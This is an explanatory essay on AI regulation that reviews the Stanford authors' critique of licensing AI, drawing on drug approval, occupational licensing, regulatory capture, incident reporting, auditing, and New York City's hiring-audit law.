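# Stanford HAI's "AI Regulatory Alignment Problem" and what past regulation suggests about licensing AI

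## The 2023 calls to license AI and the Stanford authors' objection

In November 2023, eleven researchers, most of them at Stanford University, published *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a short policy brief on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. It argues that the most popular proposals of that year could fail to address the harms that prompted them, or could damage other things that people value. The researchers are especially wary of licensing, which would ban developing or deploying an AI system until the government approves it. The title plays on the "AI alignment problem", the concern that an AI system may not pursue the goals its makers intended. The researchers think a law can similarly fail to serve its makers' goals. They set out the full argument a year later in a law review article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment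 Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024).

### The proposals of 2023

Licensing became a serious topic in Congress on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. His written statement was fairly cautious. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. In the room he went further and proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful systems, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Chief Testifies Before Congress*. The law firm Pillsbury noted two of his suggestions for the threshold: whether a model could manipulate people, and whether someone could use it to create new biological agents. Senator Lindsey Graham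 was keen, and spoke of "an agency that issues a license and can take it away". (Altman's enthusiasm did not last. His Senate testimony of May 2025 was "worlds away" from this, in the judgment of Fortune (2025).)

In July 2023 Graham and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which would have created an independent commission with an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms. A platform company, including one that offers generative AI, would have needed a license to operate once its monthly users and annual sales passed set minimums. Its executives would also have had to certify every year that it was obeying rules on disclosure, competition, privacy and the prevention of harm.

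Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley followed in September with a framework of principles for a future bill. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the framework has five parts, beginning with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. According to Guha and colleagues, companies would have needed a license to deploy "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or models for high-risk situations. To get one, they would have had to register information about the model, test it before deployment, report incidents and accept audits.

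Microsoft had published its own blueprint that spring, proposing a new federal agency and licenses for large models and the data centers that host them. When the company's president, Brad Smith, testified before the senators in September, he and the other witnesses called the Blumenthal-Hawley framework a good start, the law firm Kramer Levin reported.

These plans used different criteria for who would need a license. Altman's depended on what a model can do, while Warren and Graham's depended on how big a company is. A small laboratory with a dangerous model would need a license only under Altman's plan, and a huge platform with a harmless chatbot would need one only under Warren and Graham's. The question of whether licensing would work therefore has to be answered separately for each plan.

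### The brief, the article and the authors

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence released the brief on November 15, 2023 (Stanford HAI, 2023). The article appeared in the *George Washington Law Review* in December 2024 (volume 92, page 1473). It grew out of a symposium the review held in 2023, and most of its evidence about AI dates from that year, which matters for some of its claims.

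The paper's eleven authors include lawyers and computer scientists. Of the two lead authors, Neel Guha was studying for degrees in both fields, and Christie Lawrence trained in law and public policy. Percy Liang is a computer scientist, and Rishi Bommasani and Inioluwa Deborah Raji were doctoral students in computer science, Raji at Berkeley. Colleen Honigsberg is a law professor. Daniel Ho, the corresponding author, holds posts in law, political science and computer science, and directs the Stanford laboratory on regulation where three more of the authors worked. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

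In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (July 2023), Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly called on governments to register every model at least somewhat more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Developers would confidentially tell the registry about a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. The three described registration as a first step, and said lawmakers could later build on it by requiring licenses for particular uses, such as helping to run the power grid.

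The article that Cuéllar then co-wrote criticizes such plans and cites the July essay as an example. Officials running a registry have to decide which models to include. A threshold based on model size or the amount of computation used in training soon becomes outdated, because researchers keep getting similar abilities out of smaller models. Officials also have to check what developers tell them. Sponsors of clinical trials, for example, must report their results to a federal database, but Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55 percent of the sampled trials broke the reporting rules. They also worry about the number of models, since Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, already hosted more than 120,000.

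That last worry seems weak against the July essay, whose threshold would have covered only a handful of models at first. The point about thresholds becoming outdated is stronger, though the essay proposes looking at capabilities as well as size. Cuéllar kept working on the idea. *AI Model Registries* (2024), written in collaboration with him and O'Reilly, again recommends that national governments set up registries, and the Stanford brief also describes "lightweight" registration favorably.

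### Four tools that run into each other

The authors sort the proposals into four tools.

| Tool | What the law demands | Government review or approval | Applies before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Give the public information about an AI system | No | No |
| Registration | Give the government information about it, sometimes with a ban on unregistered use | Limited | Yes |
| Licensing | Get the government's permission to develop or deploy it | Yes | Yes |
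| Audit | Have an auditor check that it meets a law, a standard or its maker's claims | Yes | Usually no |

The entry for audits is the least settled because the article classes them as a check on systems already in use, while the brief also allows for audits before deployment.

Guha and colleagues emphasize that the categories blur in practice. Registration becomes disclosure if the agency publishes what developers register. A law that makes developers publish their scores on a fairness test in effect requires them to audit themselves. If officials must review an audit before a model can go on sale, the audit requirement is in effect a license. Pesticide makers in the United States, for example, "register" their products with the Environmental Protection Agency, which weighs costs and benefits and can refuse. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a bill lets officials say no, and at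 what point, than to go by its label.

For each tool, the authors also ask whether anyone could comply with it. They use "technical feasibility" to mean whether agreed technical methods exist. Many proposals would require watermarks, hidden signals that mark text or images as AI-generated, but experts disputed whether text watermarks could be made reliable. Institutional feasibility is whether the government has the staff, expertise and authority to administer the rule.

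### Regulatory mismatch

A feasible rule can still do no good. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote about "regulatory mismatch" in the 1980s. Stanford HAI's "AI Regulatory Alignment Problem" applies the idea to AI and also calls it "vertical misalignment".

Regulation starts when people notice a harm to something they value, such as privacy. Lawmakers cannot order companies to produce privacy, so they write an objective that a company can meet and an official can check. Companies then change their behavior to meet it. This process can fail if the objective is a poor stand-in for the value, or if companies find a way to meet the objective without reducing the harm.

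Differential privacy is an example of the second failure. It adds random noise to data so that nobody can learn much about any one person, and the strength of the protection depends on settings that the user chooses. A company could obey a law that required only "differential privacy" and still expose people's data by choosing settings so loose that they protect almost nothing.

"The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem" gives a fuller example, the 80 percent rule in hiring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that polices job discrimination, sees a warning sign when an employer selects people from a protected group at less than 80 percent of the rate for the majority group. Many companies have turned this guideline into a target for their hiring software.

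To see how that can go wrong, suppose 100 people from the majority group and 100 from a protected group apply for a job. The software picks 50 from the majority group and 30 from the protected group. The protected group's selection rate is 60 percent of the majority group's, so the software fails the test. Its engineers find that scores on a work-sample test differ a lot between the groups, so they remove that input. The software now picks 44 and 36, which raises the ratio to about 82 percent, and it passes.

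But it is hard to call the change fairer if the work sample was the best predictor of who would do the job well. In that case, 64 of the 80 people hired before the change would have been good at the job, 24 of them from the protected group. Afterwards only 52 would be, 23 of them from the protected group. The company has met its target by hiring more people from the protected group, but it is turning away capable applicants from both groups.

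This example assumes that the work sample predicts job performance. If it had measured something irrelevant to the job, dropping it to satisfy the rule would have been the right repair. These two cases cannot be distinguished by the ratio alone. Other factors also matter under the law, including whether the employer had a legitimate reason for the practice and whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Guha and colleagues add in the brief that software built strictly around the 80 percent figure may resemble a quota, which antidiscrimination law disfavors.

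### Value conflict

Sometimes a rule achieves its intended goal but conflicts with another goal. "The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem" calls this value conflict, or "horizontal misalignment".

Their main example is the trade-off between privacy and detecting bias. To find out whether a benefits program treats Black and white applicants differently, an agency has to know each applicant's race. Agencies often lack this information because the Privacy Act of 1974 tells them to collect no more personal data than they need. President Biden's executive order on racial equity later told agencies to assess their programs for disparities. Guha and colleagues report that 21 of 25 agencies said data problems hindered this work. An agency that follows the privacy rule more strictly has even less data for detecting bias, so better compliance would not have helped.

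The figure is based on what agencies said about their difficulties, so it doesn't show how many of them could have done a useful assessment anyway. Congress could address the conflict by allowing agencies to collect data on race for this one purpose and restricting who sees it. But that would still reduce privacy somewhat, and "AI Regulatory Alignment Problem" objects that proposals for AI that is private, fair, transparent, explainable and accurate all at once rarely mention such trade-offs.

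### Bioweapons, the authors' main example

The article opens with a feared disaster that did not happen. In 2010 the biologist Craig Venter announced what he called the first life form to come out of a computer. Congress held a hearing, and the press worried that amateurs would soon be making dangerous organisms at home. But a 2013 study for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics.

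Guha and colleagues saw a parallel to this in 2023. In a class exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help causing a pandemic. The researchers who reported the exercise concluded that language models would put biological weapons within reach of people with little laboratory training. The story got wide coverage and added to the calls for licensing, registration and limits on open models, which anyone can download.

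The Stanford authors reply that what matters is the risk AI adds to what already exists. In an appendix, they compare the chatbots' reported answers with passages from Wikipedia and find much the same pointers in both. If they are right, licensing language models would be a mismatch, because it would restrict one source of information and leave others open. It might even do some harm, since tests of the models had drawn attention to gaps in laboratory safety. They suggest that governments might do better to inspect laboratories and suppliers of synthetic DNA, which anyone planning such a weapon would need regardless of what they had read. They leave room for some restrictions on future versions of the most advanced models.

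Neither side had much evidence at this point. The MIT exercise had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine. The appendix compares topics on a page, but an encyclopedia cannot answer a follow-up question or work out why something failed. The 2010 episode is suggestive at best, because one false alarm about one technology is weak evidence about the next.

Later evidence is better but mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, explaining in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Two months later OpenAI, in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, treated a new product as "High" capability in biology, but said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. These are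 precautions, and each company was judging its own product. Still, they are hard to square with the view that a chatbot only repeats what is in the library.

Controlled studies have since compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with access to language models were about four times as accurate on written and computer-based tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices tried a series of laboratory tasks. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core series, compared with nearly 7 percent of those without, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models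 it tested are well behind those of late 2026.

Only part of the 2023 judgment still holds. The comparison with Wikipedia is out of date, and lawmakers can no longer assume that a language model adds almost nothing to the risk. The advice about laboratories and DNA suppliers holds up better, because the novices got stuck on hands-on work with or without AI. The authors suggested that those controls might be the better target, but if models do add to the risk, that is a reason to have both those controls and safeguards on the models. The authors' argument about whether the safeguards should take the form of a license is separate, and relies on what licensing has done in other fields.

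## What drug approval and occupational licensing suggest about licensing AI

To license a product, an agency needs a test that the product can pass or fail. Guha and colleagues use the example of car crash tests, which engineers design to resemble accidents on real roads. A good result is therefore a fair guide to how well the car will protect people. A foundation model is a broadly trained AI model that people can put to many uses, and it has no comparable set of real conditions for a test to imitate. Its makers may not know most of its uses when they build it, and some researchers call such models "taskless".

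### What the agency would test

This is a serious problem for a license that certifies a model as safe in general, but defenders of licensing mostly want narrower licenses. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes licensing AI for particular high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, so the agency would know the setting. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) proposes licensing frontier models, the most capable foundation models of their time, because of severe dangers to public safety. An agency can ask whether a model helps people make a pathogen without listing everything else they might do with it.

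An agency that licenses AI would still need a reliable way to find out whether a model is dangerous. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) report in *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* that nobody had built tests for many risks, and that researchers disagreed about how far to trust the existing tests. They cite the Stanford work in support. A model that passes its tests can also become more dangerous later if someone trains it further, finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to other software.

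Developers also keep changing their models, to fix faults or to keep up with events. Requiring a new license for every update would overwhelm the agency and delay fixes, but requiring none would let a company license one model and gradually turn it into another. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices in the United States, has begun to explore a compromise. A device maker can describe certain future updates in its application, and the approval then covers those updates, but not use in a new setting or with a new group of patients. That could work for software that reads X-rays. It is harder to see how it would work for a chatbot, because people use it in new settings every day.

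### Getting around a threshold

Most plans would license only some models, so they need a cutoff. One option is a compute threshold, which covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computation. In the brief, Guha and colleagues point out that a company could train several models below the limit and combine their outputs. If the limit were 100 units of computation, a company could train two models with 95 units each and sell a product that uses both. Neither model would need a license, although the company would have used 190 units. The company may gain little from this, because two mediocre models combined do not always perform as well as an excellent one. Lawmakers could also count all the computation behind a product, but they would need to anticipate the problem.

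After the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China in 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia designed slower ones for Chinese customers that fell under the limit, and the government tightened the rules in October 2023. Whether Nvidia evaded the original rule depends on the rule's purpose. If the government wanted to keep the fastest chips out of China, the rule worked, but if it wanted to stop Chinese companies from training advanced AI, they might have managed by using more of the slower chips.

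A cutoff based on test scores has a different weakness, since a developer could adjust a model to fail the test while keeping its abilities.

Guha and colleagues worry that small models will catch up with large ones, but one of their examples supports this only weakly. In 2023 a company called ThirdAI said it had matched GPT2-XL with about 160 times less computation. But GPT2-XL dated from 2019, and ThirdAI's model was larger, with a billion more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The example suggests that matching older models takes less computation over time. It is no evidence that models trained with little computation keep up with the newest, most expensive ones, which are the main target of most licensing plans.

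How much this matters depends on the danger. If a model is dangerous because it is more capable than everything else, including defenders' tools, a threshold that rises with the frontier will continue to cover the right models. But if some fixed level of ability is enough to help someone make a biological weapon, cheap models will eventually reach it, and licensing the expensive ones only delays the danger.

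In July 2023, Hadfield and two others proposed a national registry. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that they chose its threshold to mark where governments stop knowing what companies are building, not where danger begins. This is a good defense of a registry, because a registry with an outdated cutoff only collects less information than it should. It is a weaker defense of a license, because a licensing agency has to justify holding back the models above the threshold while ignoring those below it.

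Hadfield's registry would set no standards for models, but officials could suspend a model's registration, and commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered. This would give the government a way to shut a model out of the country's commercial market, even if its developer was foreign. That addresses part of the worry in Stanford HAI's "AI Regulatory Alignment Problem" that developers overseas would ignore an American license.

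### The record of drug and device approval

The United States already licenses some AI. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA approved its first AI medical device in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. Yearly approvals rose from 64 in 2018 to 221 in 2023. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues that frontier models should need approval before release, also mentions the FDA's AI devices. These approvals suggest that a government can license at least some AI, but the devices have narrow medical purposes, and the number of approvals is not evidence that the devices work well.

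Speed is a bigger problem. The FDA's median review of a drug application took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, but by 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months. The earlier figure includes priority applications, which normally go faster, so the drop for standard applications alone was probably larger. Researchers found that the agency had come to rely on weaker evidence, which may explain some of the time saved. An AI agency would also be tempted to accept weaker evidence, probably more so than the FDA. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a review of 2.8 years would have kept it off the market until about the start of 2026, when it was long out of date.

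Guha and colleagues argue that approval keeps small companies out, citing a study of 63 of the 355 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. The study put the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.141 billion. But that figure is an estimate of total spending on research and development, much of which would be necessary even if nobody required approval. Similarly, the cost of training a frontier AI model already excludes most companies. Better evidence comes from a study of new high-risk medical devices approved between 2001 and 2018, which found that their only meaningful competition came from established manufacturers.

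These figures measure the burden of approval but not the harm it prevents. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, recall the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug that companies had sold without adequate testing caused thousands of birth defects and deaths. An FDA reviewer had refused to allow it onto the American market. One success does not show that the benefits of approval outweigh its burdens on average, but anyone who counts only the burdens will reject every licensing requirement.

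More than half of the sampled trials in the clinical-trial registry broke the reporting rules, which is a warning about enforcement. The law allowed fines of thousands of dollars a day, but according to Guha and colleagues, federal health officials avoided punishing anyone. This is better evidence about registration than about licensing, because a company that cannot sell its product until officials are satisfied has a strong reason to hand over the documents. The comparison does fit duties that continue after approval, such as reporting accidents, because by then the company can already sell its product. Other evidence about registration is more encouraging. Research by Colleen Honigsberg, one of the Stanford authors, suggests that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register.

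### Doctors, midwives and plumbers

The evidence on occupational licensing deals more directly with who gains and who loses. A 2015 White House report, as Guha and colleagues summarize it, found that licensing reduces employment in the licensed occupations and lowers the pay of unlicensed workers relative to licensed workers with similar education and experience. According to one historical account, licensing combined with racist admission policies at unions and professional schools to push many Black practitioners out of medicine, cosmetology and plumbing.

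Other studies, which Guha and colleagues cite, found that care improved after licensing was introduced in previously unregulated parts of health care. One of them examined early laws on midwives and maternal mortality. Guha and colleagues also cite some evidence that the gains in quality shrink as requirements get stricter. These results are compatible, because a first, basic requirement may stop the worst practitioners, while later ones mostly keep out people who would have done the job well enough. If AI followed the same pattern, a basic license would be worth introducing, and the danger would come from repeatedly adding requirements.

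But AI licensing probably would not follow this pattern. Occupational licenses apply to large numbers of workers, many of whom cannot afford extra years of training, whereas a license for frontier models would apply to a few companies with large legal staffs. The lost competition would be from the next tier of developers, and how many of them were affected would depend on the threshold for requiring a license.

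The two kinds of license also protect different people. A plumber's license mainly helps customers who cannot judge a plumber's work. Most of the people at risk from an AI-assisted pandemic would have no dealings with the developer, so studies of price and quality for customers do not measure the main benefit that supporters expect from licensing AI. The evidence about discrimination applies mostly to licenses for individual engineers, which some organizations have proposed, and much less to licenses for models.

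### Who would benefit from a license

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, over the public. Guha and colleagues consider licensing especially prone to it because established firms can afford compliance costs that newcomers often cannot. They cite a study linking political spending by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health care occupations. The brief reports that the number of organizations lobbying on AI rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022. Several AI companies had supported some form of licensing, and the brief suggests their motive "may be the risk of growing competition".

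*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) extends the argument, tracing the problem to lawmakers who know they do not understand AI and ask for help from experts, who come from the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that people outside AI companies could also gain from a central regulator, because doctors, lawyers, teachers and others whose income AI threatens could press it to hold AI back. This makes the physician study more relevant to AI, since doctors who lobby for licenses in their own field might also lobby an AI agency to refuse to license a medical chatbot.

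Still, a company's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is harmful. The company may want to shut out rivals, expect a worse rule if this one fails, or think the rule is right. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and the youth group Encode Justice have no models to sell, yet both have backed a tiered federal license much like the one Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed. The lobbying figures count organizations regardless of what they asked for.

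The companies' positions also changed. By May 2025 Altman had moved a long way from the licensing agency he proposed in 2023. Birhane and colleagues report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". If licensing benefited the biggest developers so much, they might have kept asking for it. Perhaps they wanted it only while Congress seemed likely to impose some regulation anyway. In that case the 2023 proposals were partly defensive, a different motive from the one the brief suspects.

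For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none, but only a minority thought that capture had already happened to American AI policy. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up, as a way that companies shape policy. The group was small, the researchers picked it partly through personal referrals, and the interviews record only opinions. Still, the fear of weak regulation differs from the usual account, in which large companies want strict rules to keep others out.

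Birhane and colleagues reached a similar view after reviewing 100 news articles, in which they found 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture. The most common justifications included the claims that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape. The researchers did not try to measure how much capture there is, and a different set of articles might have given different proportions.

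Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. On this definition, company support for a license isn't enough to show capture, because the license must also be shown to be bad for the public. A decision not to license can also be a case of capture. Stanford HAI's "AI Regulatory Alignment Problem" gives good reasons to worry about how an agency would write and administer its requirements, but the risk of capture does not favor having no license over having one.

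### The case for licensing

Malgieri and Pasquale argue for licensing AI before release because fines come after the harm, and a rich company can treat them as a cost of doing business. A late ban can also do harm. When Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, some users who had come to depend on it were distressed. Officials who check a product before release are less likely to have to choose later between allowing a harmful product and imposing a ban that hurts its users.

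Under their plan, the developer would have the burden of proving that a high-risk system is secure, nondiscriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction. The requirements would apply first to the most troubling practices of the largest companies, for example to systems that affect more than a million people. License fees could pay for the regulator, as drug companies' fees help fund the FDA.

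This partly answers the objection about newcomers, who would be exempt at first. But it leaves a gap that Guha and colleagues noticed in the Warren-Graham bill. OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT, so a rule that covers only companies that are already big can miss the next important product. A regulator funded by fees from a few giant companies may also find it awkward to refuse them.

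American courts might object to such a license on free speech grounds, since AI systems process and produce information. Malgieri and Pasquale compare the license to a parade permit, which keeps the streets safe without denying marchers their rights. They think a carefully designed license might face only "intermediate scrutiny", a less demanding test than courts apply to laws that target particular opinions.

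Anderljung and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, base their case for licensing on the scale of the possible harm. Governments already require permission to run an airline, a power plant or a bank, and a license to deploy a frontier model would follow that practice. They think a license to develop one may also be needed, because someone could steal the model before release or its developer could use it internally. As precedents, they note that experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and that laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

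They consider licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seem inadequate. They warned that it could be excessive for the models of 2023, and they say governments should first invest in safety standards, better tests and expert staff. They concede that regulation can still strengthen incumbents even then. They suggest subsidies for small developers and a waiting period before officials can work for companies they have regulated.

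Both defenses appeared before the Stanford brief, so they address its position but don't respond to the brief itself. Guha and colleagues also disagree with Anderljung and colleagues less than it seems. Both groups think that the tests available in 2023 were not good enough and that hasty licensing could do damage. Anderljung and colleagues treat these as problems to solve on the way to licensing, while Guha and colleagues suspect that some of them, such as the lack of a fixed use, will not go away.

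In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, is more pessimistic than either. Koonin thinks the FDA is the wrong comparison because a drug is a discrete product with a known composition and a mechanism that scientists can test. Outsiders cannot tell the training of a dangerous model from ordinary computing, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. Koonin accepts that a country can regulate how people use AI within its borders, but doubts that it can control who develops AI.

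This is a strong objection to any license meant to restrain the whole world. It is weaker when a company wants to sell openly to American customers, because officials know where to find the company. Koonin writes that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account, but even Guha and colleagues, who share many of these doubts, accept that a model like GPT-4 took more computing power than any one person could get. A license to sell the largest models therefore looks much easier to enforce than a license to develop them. But it would not cover a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own use.

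## What the authors proposed instead of licences and a new agency

Guha and colleagues think governments should start by learning from what happens after AI models are released, because officials know much less about these systems than the companies that build them. Officials can do this even if they cannot reliably test a model before its release. The paper recommends that governments collect reports of harm, supervise private auditors, and rely on existing agencies, and that legislators settle conflicts between values themselves.

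### Reports of harm

Adverse event reporting systems collect reports of harm or dangerous behavior after a product is in use. In the brief, Guha and colleagues suggest that AI reports could cover anything from a wrong diagnosis by medical software to a model that generates biological pathogens. Some reports would be mandatory and others voluntary. One agency would receive them all and pass each to whichever agency already had authority, so the wrong diagnosis would presumably go to the FDA. If no agency had authority over a report, officials would know there was a gap in the law.

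Lightweight registration would make the reports more useful. If one model were found to give people dangerous instructions, officials could use the register to look for other models likely to have the same fault.

Three of the Stanford authors later developed the idea with another colleague. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, compares 11 existing reporting systems. Drug companies have had to report adverse reactions to the FDA since 1962, while doctors and patients may choose whether to report them. NASA runs a voluntary system for aviation near misses, and people who report one get some protection from penalties such as suspension of a flying certificate. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, although officials were still writing the detailed rules in 2025.

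Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with a short list of severe AI incidents that the main developers must report. Anyone else could report voluntarily. With a longer mandatory list, officials might receive so many trivial reports that they miss the serious ones.

The main attraction of adverse event reporting is its low cost. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that such a system need not involve massive new spending or a new agency. That is probably true of collecting reports, but somebody also has to investigate them. Gailmard and colleagues describe the federal cybersecurity agency's budget of just under $3 billion as relatively modest. That budget covers much more than reporting, but the government's AI Safety Institute had only $10 million in 2024.

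Reports are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people use a product. Suppose officials receive 50 reports about a chatbot with 100 million users and 10 about a chatbot with one million. The second chatbot has 20 times as many reports per user. People can report only the problems they notice, and someone who gets subtly wrong medical advice may never find out.

A more serious objection is that most reports come after the harm. In the 1930s more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine sold without safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a drug went on sale, and mandatory reporting followed in 1962. The FDA's reports therefore catch what its approval process has missed, and citing them as a precedent for reports instead of approval leaves out the approval that came first. Cybersecurity is a closer match, since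 most software needs no approval.

Reports of near misses partly answer the objection, since the brief's pathogen example would count even if nobody was hurt. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal for outsiders to report faults in AI models, much as security researchers report flaws in software. But a person using a model to build a weapon will not file a report, and a system limited to products in use would miss developers' own tests before release, which provide much of the early evidence of dangerous abilities. Reporting therefore seems well suited to frequent, visible harms, but much weaker against the rare catastrophes that many supporters of licensing worry about.

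*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that audits before release may not prevent every incident, because some abilities emerge only later. This is a good reason to require incident reports whether or not a country also licenses AI. Incident reporting has gained supporters outside Stanford, including the Federation of American Scientists and the Center for Data Innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

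### Auditors and who pays them

An audit's value depends on how free the auditor is to report unfavorable findings. HireVue, which sells hiring software, announced that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Guha and colleagues report that the company appears to have severely limited what the auditors examined, and that it let people read the audit only if they signed a nondisclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring company, advertised a "neutral third party" audit, but it had framed the auditors' questions itself.

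The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year randomized trial with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

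Guha and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that auditors are more truthful when the audited company does not pay them. But the trial changed several things at once, so its result does not isolate the effect of payment. Rechecking may have mattered just as much, and it was possible because a second person can measure pollution again. An auditor deciding whether an AI model is "fair" or "safe" has no equivalent measurement to take.

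Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford authors, found a similar problem among health inspectors. Even when they observed identical conditions, they disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to cite a major violation, which bias toward the business does not explain. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. AI auditing would need both independent auditors and a clearer idea of what they should check.

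Guha and colleagues suggest the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as a model for providing both. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Firms that audit American public companies must register with the board, follow its auditing standards and let it inspect samples of their work. The board is a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

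Studies have found that the board's inspections improved audits in the United States and abroad. Yet the board expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits it inspected in 2022. Some critics conclude that it is too gentle with accounting firms, while the firms complain that it punishes technicalities. We can't tell who is right from this figure, because the board deliberately selects many risky audits, so the rate for all audits may be lower. A deficiency also means only that the auditor did too little work to support a conclusion, and the company's accounts may still be correct.

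The board is also politically vulnerable. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate dropped that provision, and the board kept operating, with a smaller budget for 2026. A similar body for AI could face the same pressure, and it would not have two decades of results to cite in its defence.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose giving private firms a bigger role. The government would decide what outcome it wanted, such as hiring software that does not discriminate, and license private regulators that could show they achieved it. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would set detailed requirements and check compliance. Competition among the regulators could produce better tests, but it might also make them lenient, since their customers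 would be the companies they regulate. The plan would depend on whether the government could spot a lenient regulator and take away its licence, which requires some of the expertise the plan is meant to supply.

Hadfield notes that developers already hire outside groups to look for dangerous abilities in their models. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier developers. These efforts may help create an auditing profession with common methods. But the arrangement still resembles the old audit system in Gujarat as long as developers choose the auditors and decide what they may see.

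### New York City's hiring law

New York City has already tried mandatory AI audits. Its Local Law 144, adopted in 2021, applies to software that helps employers choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias and must publish the results. Auditors calculate how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compare the rates. The city planned to start enforcing the law in January 2023 but postponed this twice after receiving many comments and questions about what the audits required.

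The law finally took effect that July. In September, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported finding published results from only five companies. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reported that Cornell researchers also found few employers complying. One reason is that employers decide whether the law applies to them. It covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions, so an employer can claim its software does neither. Many employers also lacked data on applicants' race and gender, so they ran into the same conflict between protecting privacy and detecting bias that federal agencies faced.

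Enforcement was poor too. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law relies on complaints, but three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls went to the wrong place. The city's review of 32 companies had found one possible violation. State auditors found 17 that the city had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

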